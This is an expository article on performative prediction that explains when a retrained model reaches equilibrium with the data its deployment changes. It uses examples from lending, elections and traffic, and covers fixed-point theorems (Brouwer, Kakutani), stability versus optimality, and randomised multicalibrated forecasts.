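# Existence of equilibrium when a deployed model changes the data it is retrained on

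## What does it mean for a model to be in equilibrium with the data it changes?

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies predictions that change what they predict. Ordinary theory treats the data as given, so a developer who fits a model to past records expects new cases to look like them. This may not hold once people act on the model's output. For example, drivers who choose the road with the shortest forecast delay can congest it, and a video site that features the clips it expects people to watch leads more people to watch them. When the developer retrains on the new data and deploys the result, the data change again. A model is in equilibrium when it is already the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data gives no reason to replace it.

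*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which set up the formal theory, gives the standard example of a bank that estimates an applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so her risk of default rises further. Because the bank fitted its model to borrowers on the old rates, its risk scores are now too low for the people it marked as risky. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) adds a second channel, in which applicants learn what the model rewards and change their payment patterns to match, which disrupts the correlations the model relied on.

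Judging by a large randomised trial in Mexico, interest rates have a fairly weak effect on default in real lending. Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, followed 144,000 holders of one credit card, to whom the bank had assigned annual rates between 15% and 45% for 26 months. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, against a base of 19%, and had no effect on the newest borrowers. Regulators at the central bank had predicted a drop of 8.6 points. So the feedback exists, at least for established customers, and comes to about 0.08 points of default for each percentage point of interest.

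### The distribution map and the two solution concepts

Perdomo and colleagues represent the whole feedback loop with a single function, the distribution map. It assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that appears when θ is in use. Strictly, θ is the list of numbers that specifies the model. For the bank, θ determines everyone's score and hence their interest rate, and D(θ) describes the applications and repayments that follow. The map doesn't specify the mechanism. Borrowers may default because of the rate, rewrite their applications, or go to another lender, and D(θ) describes only the combined result. The bank normally doesn't know the map, because it has seen D(θ) only for the models it has tried.

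This notation carries a strong assumption. Because D depends only on θ, the same model must induce the same data whenever the bank deploys it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, point out that deployment is then the only cause of change, so the theory leaves out outside causes such as recessions. Kehrenberg and colleagues spell out two further consequences. The population has no memory, so it reacts to each model as if it were the first, and it has finished reacting before its data are treated as D(θ). That reaction might take hours for traffic and years for loans.

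In credit, the Mexican trial gives some reason to doubt that the data depend only on the current model. The bank had also required some customers to pay at least 10% of their balance each month and others only 5%, then returned everyone to the same minimum. Castellanos and colleagues report that customers who had the higher minimum during the trial later defaulted about 1 percentage point less often than the rest, perhaps because they had run up less debt. The data still differed with customers' history, even though everyone now had the same minimum payment rate. In the stateful variant of the theory, the data can depend on earlier models too, but the basic definitions and theorems concern the case where they depend only on the current one.

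Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a single observation z; for the bank, this measures how far the score was from what the borrower did. An average loss now needs two slots, one for the model under test and one for the model that was in use when the data arose:

R(θ′, θ) = the expected loss of model θ′ on data from D(θ).

Perdomo and colleagues call this the decoupled performative risk. When both arguments are the same model, it is called the performative risk, PR(θ) = R(θ, θ), which is the loss the bank incurs while θ is in use.

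Two definitions of a "best" model follow, and they are easy to confuse because they differ by a single prime mark.

- A model θ is performatively stable if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ′, θ) for every alternative θ′. The data stay fixed at D(θ), and no other model fits them better.
- A model θ is a performative optimum if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ′, θ′) for every alternative θ′. Each alternative now faces the data that it would itself produce.

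The optimum has the lowest performative risk of all models, so no stable model can have a lower one. Neither optimality nor stability implies the other.

Stability is the equilibrium notion, and its link to retraining is direct. Define the retraining map G by letting G(θ) be the model, or the set of models, with the lowest expected loss on D(θ). Deploying a model, collecting the new data, refitting completely and deploying again amounts to applying G over and over, a procedure known as repeated risk minimisation. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged, as squaring returns 0 and 1. A stable model is a fixed point of G: the developer refits, and the same model comes back. (Where several models fit D(θ) equally well, it is enough that θ is one of them.)

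A developer can test whether a model is stable using data collected under that model. In the check Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, the developer finds the model that best fits those data and sees whether it outperforms the current model on them. There is no such check for optimality, because it depends on how other models would perform on data that nobody has collected. They compare a stable point to an echo chamber. The data collected under the model never contradict it, though a better model may exist.

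### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with an example small enough to solve by hand. Each toss of a coin comes with a visible feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and the chance of heads depends both on X and on the model:

P(heads | X) = ½ + μX + aθX.

The model forecasts a probability of heads of ½ + θX, with θ between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error. The coin's baseline bias is μ, and the strength of the feedback is a (ε in Perdomo and colleagues). If heads stands for default and X = +1 marks a risky applicant, this is a crude version of the bank example, in which a higher score for the risky group raises that group's default rate.

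Suppose μ = a = 0.2 and the first model has θ = 0, so it forecasts 0.5 every time. The coin then lands heads in 70% of tosses with X = +1 and 30% of tosses with X = −1. Squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the average outcome, so the best refit forecasts 0.7 and 0.3, which means θ = 0.2. Deploying that model adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the bias. Heads now come up 74% of the time when X = +1, so the forecast of 0.7, which matched the old data, is 0.04 too low. The next three refits give θ = 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496.

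In general, the retraining map is G(θ) = μ + aθ. The stable model solves θ = μ + aθ, so θ = μ/(1 − a), which is 0.25 here. When this model is in use and X = +1, it forecasts heads with probability 0.75, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time.

The optimum takes one more line. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, so (Y − ½)² is always ¼ and X² is always 1, and the performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2θ(μ + aθ) + θ² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2a)θ².

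Performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2a), or 0.333, where it is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 at the stable model. At θ = 0.333 the model forecasts heads with probability 0.833 when X = +1, but the coin lands heads only 76.7% of the time, so the model with the lower risk is the miscalibrated one. Its risk is lower because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. In the bank example, the optimal score overstates how likely risky applicants are to default, which makes more of them default and makes their outcomes easier to predict. Performative risk measures only predictive loss, so it doesn't include the effect on borrowers.

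Retraining would also move the model away from the optimum, θ = 0.333. On the data that this model produces, the best refit is θ = 0.267, with an apparent loss of 0.1789. Deploying the refit changes the data and raises its loss to 0.1860, which is higher than the loss of the model it replaced. A developer who looked only at the loss on the latest data would mistake the refit for an improvement until its release.

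The Mexican figures allow a rough estimate of *a* for an actual lender. If the lender adds two points of interest for every extra point of predicted default, and each point of interest adds 0.08 points of default, then *a* is about 0.17. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because it assumes that the effect is linear and the same for every borrower, which the null result for the newest borrowers contradicts.

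These calculations all use the full distribution D(θ), but a real lender refits on a finite sample. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, split the resulting error into the current round's sampling error and the error inherited from earlier rounds, whose inaccurate models have already shifted the data. They apply this to lending-style policies and to language-model systems that help generate and select their own training data. Because an equilibrium is defined on the full distributions, retraining on finite samples can at most stay close to it. For the coin, with 1,000 tosses per round, the refits end up scattered around 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.014.

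### Terms from analysis

Theorems about stable models place conditions on three things: the set of available models, the loss, and the distribution map.

The set of models is usually required to be convex and compact. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The interval from 0 to 1 is convex, but the set containing only 0 and 1 is not, because ½ is missing. When each model is described by finitely many numbers, a set of models is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact with its endpoints but not without them, because the models ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on approach 0, which is then outside the set. The whole number line is not compact either, because a sequence of models can grow without limit. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which can guarantee a stable model however strong the feedback, requires both conditions.

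A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two points on it, as with θ² or |θ|. It is γ-strongly convex if it also curves enough to lie above each of its tangents by at least γ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. The function θ² has γ = 2, while a straight line is convex with γ = 0. Strong convexity matters for retraining because it gives the loss a single minimum, which a slight change in the data cannot move very far.

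A loss is β-smooth, in the joint sense that Perdomo and colleagues use, if its gradient in θ changes by at most β per unit change in the model and by at most β per unit change in the data point. The coin's squared loss is smooth with β = 2. The function |θ| is not smooth for any β, because its slope jumps from −1 to +1 at zero.

The remaining conditions concern how far the data move. The Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, treats two probability distributions as two piles of earth and measures the least work that turns one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. Turning a coin with 70% heads into one with 74% means moving 0.04 of the probability from 0 to 1, so the distance is 0.04. Sensitivity L is the largest such change in the data per unit of change in the model:

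W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

Changing the coin's model from 0 to 0.2 moved the data by 0.04, which gives L = 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, equal to a. A weather forecast that doesn't affect the weather has L = 0.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) combines the three constants into one number, the feedback strength ρ = Lβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ. L measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly that movement affects the loss, and γ how strongly the curvature of the loss keeps its minimum from shifting. In the coin example, L = 0.2 and β = γ = 2, so ρ = 0.2. The bound is exact here, as the distance to the stable model fell by a factor of five each round, from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

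### Existence, uniqueness, convergence and quality

Discussions of retraining often conflate four questions: whether a stable model exists, whether there is only one, whether retraining reaches it, and whether it is any good. The first three are easy to conflate in the coin example because the answer to each is yes when feedback is mild.

Stronger feedback separates them. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies predictions of a quantity such as how long visitors watch a video. The average outcome is s + bf, where s is a stable signal, perhaps the video's quality, and f is the forecast. The forecast affects the outcome because the site shows videos with high forecasts more prominently. (Hardt writes β for b, but this β is unrelated to smoothness.) Refitting by least squares replaces f with s + bf. This is the same rule as for the coin, except that watch time is not a probability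 and b can be any size. Here are the possibilities for a single video, with made-up values of s and b.

| Signal s | Feedback b | Stable forecasts | Retraining from f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, … |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1, 3, 7, 15, … |
| 1 | 1 | none | 1, 2, 3, 4, … |
| 0 | 1 | every number | stays at 0 |

With s = b = 1 the outcome is always one unit ahead of the forecast, whatever the forecast is, and no equilibrium exists. Remove the signal and keep b = 1, and every forecast comes true, so there are as many equilibria as there are forecasts and the starting point alone decides which one the developer gets. The rows with b = −1 and b = 2 each have a single stable forecast that retraining never finds unless it starts there. In the first of these the forecasts defeat themselves and retraining flips between two values for ever;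 in the second they reinforce themselves and retraining runs away. (Hardt's remedy is a penalty on large forecasts, which can tame the runaway case, though it generally settles on a different point from the original equilibrium.)

A stable model can have a higher loss than the optimum even when it is unique and retraining converges to it from every starting point, as in the coin example.

People probably merge the questions partly because of the best-known theorem in the field. Perdomo and colleagues showed that when ρ is below 1, a stable model exists, is unique, and repeated risk minimisation converges to it. The condition ρ < 1 is sufficient for an equilibrium to exist but not necessary, though a reader can easily mistake it for both. When ρ is 1 or more, the theorem does not apply, but an equilibrium can still exist, as it does when b = 2.

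## Can a public forecast that changes its own outcome come true?

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, claimed that economics and statistics alone could never produce valid economic forecasts. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise his reasoning, a forecast published with enough authority sets off economic activity that changes the outcome. If the forecaster corrects for this reaction, the public reacts to the corrected forecast, which then needs correcting too, and so on without end. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false forecast that comes true because people react to it. In his example, a sound bank fails because its depositors hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money.

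Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which the people concerned never hear, from public ones, and asked when a public forecast of a market price can change behaviour and still be right. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or the expected loser (an underdog effect). Both papers treated a correct forecast as a fixed point.

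### The fixed point of a reaction function

Let ŷ be the published forecast and y the outcome, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reaction function R gives the outcome that each forecast causes, so y = R(ŷ). (This R is unrelated to the risk R(θ′, θ).) A forecast comes true when ŷ = R(ŷ), which makes it a fixed point of R, just as a stable model is a fixed point of the retraining map.

Such a point exists because, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, if X is a non-empty, convex and compact set in n-dimensional space, every continuous function from X to itself has a fixed point. A function is continuous if its output never jumps, so that a small enough change in the input changes the output as little as one likes. Using n dimensions lets the theorem cover a forecaster who publishes several linked numbers at once, such as the prices of n goods.

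The proof is short when the forecast is a single number. Let g(ŷ) = R(ŷ) − ŷ be the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. At ŷ = 0 the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, so g(0) ≥ 0. At ŷ = 1 it cannot be higher, so g(1) ≤ 0. If R is continuous, so is g, and by the intermediate value theorem g(ŷ) = 0 for some ŷ in [0, 1], which means R(ŷ) = ŷ. Geometrically, a continuous line that runs from the left edge of a square to its right edge and stays inside the square must touch the diagonal.

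Simon's election case works out as follows, with made-up numbers. Candidate A would get 58% of the vote if the pollster predicted a tie, and for every point by which the forecast for A exceeds 50%, she loses 0.6 points to the underdog:

R(ŷ) = 0.58 − 0.6(ŷ − 0.5).

If the pollster publishes 58%, A gets 53.2%. Correcting the forecast to 53.2% would give A 56.1%, and correcting it again to 56.1% would give her 54.3%. This regress seemed to make public forecasting hopeless, but the pollster can avoid it by solving ŷ = R(ŷ), which gives 55%. Publishing 55% lowers A's share by three points, from 58% to 55%, so the forecast comes true. With a bandwagon effect of the same strength, the minus sign before 0.6 becomes a plus, and the forecast that comes true is 70%.

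The corrections converge to 55% in this example, but the theorem holds whether or not they converge. It also allows more than one correct forecast. Suppose A gets 30% of the vote whenever the forecast is below 40% and 70% whenever it is above 60%, with her share rising in a straight line in between. Forecasts of 30%, 50% and 70% would then all come true. A pollster who cares only about being right could publish either 30% or 70%, and that choice would decide the election.

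A forecaster may also know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If A loses 0.3 points for each point of forecast lead but the pollster assumes 0.6, the pollster publishes 55% and A gets 56.5%. In a model of markets with uncertainty, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved. This result suggests that Grunberg and Modigliani were too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulties of social prediction were those of private prediction.

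### Votes are whole numbers

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon was not justified in using continuous variables, because voters make separate choices and Brouwer's theorem does not hold on a set of separate points. Simon replied the same year and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). In *In short*, a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, Barrow still maintained that the theorem cannot apply to discrete systems such as choices.

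A public forecast that changes its own outcome sometimes cannot come true. Suppose the only voter in an election votes for A exactly when the pollster predicts that she won't. A forecast of no votes for A is then wrong, and so is a forecast of one.

In a large electorate, though, the forecast's error may be tiny. Suppose each voter switches sides at some particular value of the forecast, so that R is a step function. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the outcome starts at or above it and ends at or below it, so at some point the outcome either equals the forecast or jumps from above it to below it. A forecast made at that jump misses by no more than the jump's height. With a million voters, no two of whom switch at the same value, some forecast is within one vote of the result. If instead each voter's probability of choosing A varies continuously with the forecast, A's expected share does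 too, and some forecast matches it exactly. A's actual share will differ from the expected share, but with a million independent voters its standard deviation is at most 0.05 percentage points.

Aubert's second objection was that mathematics alone cannot establish facts about society. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues similarly that Simon's proof depends mainly on a claim about people, which the paper classes as "protosociological", and little on the mathematics. This is a fair description of what Simon proved. His theorem holds only if the electorate reacts continuously to the forecast, and whether a given electorate does so is an empirical matter. But Morgenstern had claimed that public forecasts were necessarily invalid, and one coherent example of an electorate that reacts to a forecast and still confirms it is enough to refute that.

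Aubert also thought the proof unnecessary, since pollsters have published forecasts that turned out right. But voters may have ignored those forecasts, so their accuracy alone doesn't show that a forecast can change votes and still be correct.

Discreteness matters much more when many people react at the same point. Suppose 8% of voters back whichever candidate the pollster expects to lose, so that candidate A gets 54% if the forecast for her is below 50%, and 46% otherwise. Every forecast misses by at least four points, and every forecast other than 50% predicts the wrong winner. Adding more voters doesn't fix this. Such cut-offs are common where institutions act on predictions, for example when a bank refuses every applicant above a certain risk score.

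### Accuracy when reactions jump

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who randomises can be accurate even when reactions jump, if accuracy means passing a chosen set of statistical tests. The setting is closer to machine learning than Simon's was, because a model uses features x, such as age and smoking history, to issue a separate forecast ŷ for each person rather than one forecast for a whole electorate. The forecast may affect that person's outcome y in any way that keeps y within a fixed range, but it may not affect the features. Heart disease roughly fits, since a high risk score can lead to treatment that prevents the disease but cannot change how long the patient has already smoked. The set-up also assumes that nobody's outcome depends on other people's forecasts, which would exclude drivers who slow one another down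 by all choosing the road forecast to be fast.

Each test is a function c(x, ŷ) that assigns a weight to every case. The forecasts pass if the weighted errors nearly cancel:

|E[c(x, ŷ)(y − ŷ)]| ≤ ε for every test c in the collection.

A test that equals 1 everywhere checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, the standard Perdomo attributes to the 1954 papers. A test that equals 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else makes the same check among smokers. The test c = ŷ detects errors that go in opposite directions for high and low forecasts. Forecasts that pass every test in the collection are performatively multicalibrated.

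For yes-or-no outcomes, an equivalent standard is outcome indistinguishability. Forecasts meet it if no test in a chosen collection can distinguish the real patient records from copies in which each outcome is replaced by the toss of a coin that comes up "ill" with probability ŷ. Each test is a function A(x, ŷ, y) of the whole record and corresponds to the weight c(x, ŷ) = A(x, ŷ, 1) − A(x, ŷ, 0) in the formula above.

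Suppose doctors treat every patient whose forecast is 50% or more, and that 20% of treated patients and 80% of untreated ones fall ill. If all patients receive the same forecast, it is wrong by at least 30 points. A forecaster can instead give a random half of them a forecast of 49% and the rest 51%. The first group goes untreated and 80% fall ill, while the second is treated and 20% fall ill. The average forecast and the average outcome are then both 50%, so the error on the constant test is zero. The error on the test c = ŷ is only 0.003, and it approaches zero as the two forecasts move closer to 50%.

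Which forecasters pass depends heavily on the choice of tests. The constant test alone would also accept a forecaster who told half the patients 0% and the other half 100%, though each forecast would be wrong by 80 points. The test c = ŷ rejects that forecaster, with an error of 0.4. But a test that equals 1 when the forecast is at least 50% and 0 otherwise would reject the forecasts of 49% and 51% too, with an error of 0.155. Perdomo's guarantee for a finite collection doesn't cover this test, because it requires tests that are continuous in the forecast and this one is discontinuous at 50%. The guarantee therefore requires continuity of the forecaster's tests instead of the public's reaction. This is an advantage because the forecaster chooses the tests and doesn't control the reaction. It is also a weakness, at least in this example, because the tests leave out the cut-off the doctors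 use, and anyone who compared treated with untreated patients would notice the errors at once.

### How the forecaster finds such forecasts

Perdomo's construction starts with an algorithm that handles cases one at a time. One choice is K29, from Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, which in a simple form works like this. Take m tests, each continuous in the forecast and with values between −1 and 1. For each test cⱼ, the algorithm keeps a running total Aⱼ of the weighted errors cⱼ(x, ŷ)(y − ŷ) on past cases. When a new patient arrives with features x, it computes

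S(ŷ) = A₁c₁(x, ŷ) + … + Aₘcₘ(x, ŷ)

and looks for a forecast at which S is zero. If S is positive for every forecast it announces 1, and if S is negative for every forecast it announces 0.

The tests are continuous in ŷ, so S is too, and by the intermediate value theorem one of these three options is always available. This is Simon's argument again, except that the continuous function now comes from the forecaster's own records. Under each option, S(ŷ)(y − ŷ) cannot be positive for any outcome y. For example, when S is positive everywhere, the forecast is 1 and the outcome cannot exceed it.

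That is enough to keep every total small. Each new case changes the sum of the squared totals by 2S(ŷ)(y − ŷ), which is never positive, plus a term no larger than m. After n cases the sum is therefore at most mn, so no single total exceeds √(mn), and no test's average error exceeds √(m/n). The proof doesn't depend on how patients react, so these bounds hold even if a tiny change in the forecast changes their reaction sharply.

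After n cases, the algorithm has used n forecasting rules, one for each case. For every new patient, the forecaster draws one of these rules at random and announces its forecast. A patient reacts only to the number she hears, so her expected weighted error is the average over all n rules, and the errors cancel as they did in the records, apart from sampling error. With two tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound on the remaining error is about 0.09 after 10,000 cases and 0.009 after a million. The method requires many cases from a population whose features and reactions stay the same, so it doesn't help a pollster forecasting a single election.

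Accuracy in this sense also brings a form of stability. Suppose outcomes are yes-or-no, the loss is half the squared error, and H is a set of benchmark models. If the forecasts pass the tests ŷ − ½ and h(x) − ½, for every model h in H, to within ε, then no model in H has a loss more than 2ε lower than theirs on the data they produce. In the medical example, half of all patients fall ill, and as the two random forecasts approach 50%, the most that any constant forecast could improve on them on those data shrinks to zero. If the forecaster instead gave everyone exactly 50%, every patient would get treatment, 20% would fall ill, and refitting would change the forecast to 20%.

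This equilibrium differs from a performatively stable model in that it is a lottery over forecasting rules and need not belong to H. A developer who must deploy one model from a fixed set, and whose model may change people's features as well as their outcomes, needs a different existence theorem. (Accuracy is no guarantee of usefulness either, since a forecast near 50% for every patient tells a doctor very little.)

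## When does Kakutani's theorem guarantee a stable model?

When a developer must settle on one model, the usual existence theorem is Shizuo Kakutani's, published in 1941 as a generalisation of Brouwer's. Brouwer's theorem applies to functions, which return a single output for each input. Retraining may not be a function, because several models can fit the same data equally well. For example, if a lender's records list both monthly and annual income, the developer can move weight from one column to the other without changing any prediction, so the versions fit equally well however much data the developer collects.

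The same thing can happen with a single forecast. Suppose a navigation service publishes a number θ between 0 and 1 as its forecast of whether a bridge will jam, with 1 for a certain jam. Higher forecasts keep more drivers away, so the chance of a jam falls as the forecast rises (the numbers are made up):

p(θ) = 0.8 − 0.6θ.

The service refits by minimising the absolute error |y − θ|, where the outcome y is 1 if the bridge jams and 0 if it doesn't. On the data that θ produces, another forecast θ′ has expected loss

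R(θ′, θ) = p(θ)(1 − θ′) + (1 − p(θ))θ′ = p(θ) + (1 − 2p(θ))θ′.

This is a straight line in θ′, so it is convex but not strongly convex. If a jam is likelier than not, the line slopes down and the best refit is 1. If a jam is less likely than not, the best refit is 0. At θ = ½ the chance of a jam is exactly ½, the line is flat, and every forecast from 0 to 1 fits equally well. The retraining map is therefore set-valued, meaning that it assigns a set of models to each model:

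- G(θ) = {1} when θ < ½
- G(θ) = [0, 1] when θ = ½
- G(θ) = {0} when θ > ½

Its graph lies in a square, with the deployed forecast on the horizontal axis and the best refits on the vertical axis. The graph runs along the top edge from the left corner to the middle, drops straight down to the bottom edge, and follows that edge to the right corner. The diagonal, where the refit equals the deployed forecast, meets the graph only at the midpoint of the vertical drop, so θ = ½ is the only stable forecast.

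Brouwer's theorem doesn't directly establish that this point exists, because it requires a continuous function. A tie-breaking rule, such as always taking the highest of the best-fitting forecasts, would turn G into an ordinary function, but that function jumps from 1 to 0 without touching the diagonal. Perdomo and colleagues allow an arbitrary choice among tied models when they define retraining, and here almost any choice would select an unstable forecast instead of the stable one. A set-valued map keeps all the tied models, including the stable one.

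### The conditions of the theorem

Let Θ be a non-empty, convex and compact set in n-dimensional space, and let G assign to each θ in Θ a non-empty, convex subset G(θ) of Θ. If G has a closed graph, then by Kakutani's theorem it has a fixed point, meaning a model θ that belongs to G(θ).

A closed graph contains all its limit points, so if the models θ₁, θ₂, … approach θ, and best refits φ₁, φ₂, … to their data approach φ, then φ is a best refit to the data from θ. In the bridge example, the pairs (0.49, 1), (0.499, 1) and so on approach (½, 1) along the top edge, and (½, 1) is in the graph because 1 is among the best refits at ½. The pairs (0.51, 0), (0.501, 0) and so on approach (½, 0) along the bottom edge, and (½, 0) is also in the graph.

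The vertical drop shows why the theorem requires both convex sets and a closed graph. If only the drop's two endpoints remained, the graph would still be closed, but G(½) would be {0, 1}, which is not convex, and the diagonal would pass through the gap, leaving no fixed point. If only the top endpoint remained, G(½) would be convex, but the graph would lack its limit point (½, 0), and there would again be no fixed point.

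Many papers state the theorem with upper hemicontinuity instead of a closed graph. G is upper hemicontinuous at θ if, for any positive distance, every model in G(θ′) lies within that distance of some model in G(θ) whenever θ′ is close enough to θ. The set may suddenly grow at a point, as in the example from {1} to [0, 1], but it must include every model that the neighbouring sets approach. When Θ is compact and each G(θ) includes its boundary, the two conditions are equivalent.

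### The existence proof

Perdomo and colleagues apply Kakutani's theorem to retraining in Proposition 4.1 of their paper. They conclude that a performatively stable model exists if the set of models Θ is compact and convex, the loss ℓ(z; θ) is convex in θ and jointly continuous in z and θ, and the distribution map has a finite sensitivity L. Their short proof relies on Berge's maximum theorem (1959). The full proof follows for the case where the data stay within a bounded region.

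The expected loss R(θ′, θ) has to be continuous in both arguments. Changing θ′ slightly while the data stay the same changes the loss only slightly on every data point, because a continuous function on a bounded, closed region varies evenly across it. Changing θ slightly moves the data only slightly in Wasserstein distance, and this changes the average of any continuous function on the region only slightly. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of change in the data point, there is even an explicit bound: moving a unit of probability a distance d changes the average loss by at most Kd, so

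|R(θ′, θ₁) − R(θ′, θ₂)| ≤ K · W₁(D(θ₁), D(θ₂)) ≤ KL‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

Next, G(θ) is never empty. A continuous function on a compact set has a minimum, so some model in Θ has the lowest expected loss on D(θ). Without compactness, the loss could keep falling forever as the model's parameters grew, leaving no best refit.

The closed graph follows from a short argument about limits. Let θₖ approach θ, and let φₖ be a best refit to the data from θₖ, with φₖ approaching φ. For every alternative model ψ,

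R(φₖ, θₖ) ≤ R(ψ, θₖ).

Since R is continuous, both sides converge, and in the limit R(φ, θ) ≤ R(ψ, θ). This holds for every ψ, so φ is a best refit to the data from θ. The proof uses only this part of Berge's theorem.

The set G(θ) is convex. If two models φ and φ′ both attain the lowest expected loss m on D(θ), then any model tφ + (1 − t)φ′, with t from 0 to 1, belongs to Θ because Θ is convex. The expected loss is an average of convex functions and is therefore convex, so this model's expected loss is at most tm + (1 − t)m = m. It cannot be lower than m, the minimum, so this model is also a best refit. The proof uses the convexity of the loss only in this step.

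All the conditions of Kakutani's theorem now hold, and some θ is among the best refits to the data it produces.

Berge's full theorem also allows the set of available choices to change with θ, as long as it changes continuously. Ordinary retraining doesn't need this, since the developer chooses from the same Θ every time, but *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does. In its setting, deploying a policy (a rule for choosing actions in an environment) changes the rewards and how each action leads to the next situation. The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible frequencies depend on the environment, and therefore on the deployed policy. With the environment held fixed, the total reward and the constraints are linear in these frequencies, so any mixture of two optimal solutions is optimal, and Kakutani's theorem guarantees a stable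 policy.

### Which assumptions the proof can spare

The argument uses L only to conclude that R is continuous, so a distribution map that is merely continuous would also work. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a share θ of drivers will use a road, and the share who actually use it is 1 − √θ. Raising the forecast from 0 to 0.0001 cuts the actual share by 0.01, which is 100 times the change in the forecast, and this ratio grows without limit as the increase from 0 gets smaller. So no finite L exists, but with squared loss the best refit is 1 − √θ, which is continuous, and a forecast of about 0.382 is stable.

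Wood and Dall'Anese (2022), in *Stochastic Saddle Point Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, study a problem in which one side minimises a quantity that the other maximises, and the data depend on both decisions. In their main example, two electric-vehicle charging companies set prices, and demand at each responds to both prices. Retraining means solving the whole problem again on the latest data. They use Kakutani's theorem to prove that, under continuity, some pair of decisions solves the problem on the data it produces if the objective is convex for the minimising side and concave for the maximising side.

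Continuity is a condition on a bank's whole pool of applicants, so it can hold even when the bank treats two nearly identical people very differently, as it does if it refuses everyone above a certain risk score. If applicants' scores vary smoothly, a small change in the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff, and the data change only a little. But if many people react at the same point, as some voters did in the election example, the data can jump. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives an example in which a jump leaves no stable model.

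Finite sensitivity is stronger than the proof needs in one respect, but it is not sufficient when the data are unbounded, which the proposition allows. A small Wasserstein distance then does not guarantee a small change in expected loss. For example, let θ range from 0 to 1, and let the outcome z be 1/θ with probability θ² and 0 otherwise (always 0 if θ = 0). The distribution map has sensitivity 3, and the average outcome is θ, so it shrinks to 0 as θ does. But the average of z² is 1 for every θ above 0 and drops to 0 at θ = 0.

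If the loss is ½θ² − θ(1 − z²), which is continuous in both arguments and strongly convex in θ, the best refit is 1 minus the average of z². This equals 0 when θ > 0 and 1 when θ = 0, so no model is stable. The example meets every condition in the proposition as Perdomo and colleagues state it, so the proposition needs a further condition. Requiring bounded data is enough. Another sufficient condition is that the loss grows at most linearly in the data, at a rate that holds for all models in Θ, because averages of such functions converge when the data distributions converge in Wasserstein-1 distance.

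The extra condition is mild for common losses but worth checking. Logistic regression, which many lenders use to predict default, has a loss that grows linearly in the features. The squared loss (y − θ)² grows with y², but that term is the same for every θ, so dropping it does not change any comparison between models. The remainder, θ² − 2yθ, is linear in y. In linear regression, the loss (y − θx)² contains θ²x², which is quadratic in the feature and depends on the model, so the developer needs either bounded features and outcomes or a distribution map that is continuous in a stricter distance that also controls squares.

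### When Brouwer's theorem is enough

If the loss is strongly convex, each data distribution has exactly one best refit. G is then an ordinary function, and for a function into a compact set, having a closed graph is equivalent to being continuous. Brouwer's theorem therefore applies, so Kakutani's is unnecessary.

Differentiable losses allow another route, even if they are only convex. Instead of refitting completely, the developer takes one step downhill on the current data and, if the step leads outside Θ, moves to the nearest point of Θ:

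T(θ) = the point of Θ nearest to θ − η∇R(θ, θ).

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the first argument, the model under test, and η is the step size. T maps each model to a single model, however many best refits there are. It is continuous whenever the gradient is, and Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a fixed point, a model at which the loss has no downward slope in any feasible direction. If the loss is convex, such a model is stable, as Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) uses this kind of map for a population in which only some people adapt to the model. In the bridge example, the slope of the expected loss at the deployed forecast is 1 − 2p(θ) = 1.2θ − 0.6, which is zero only at θ = ½.

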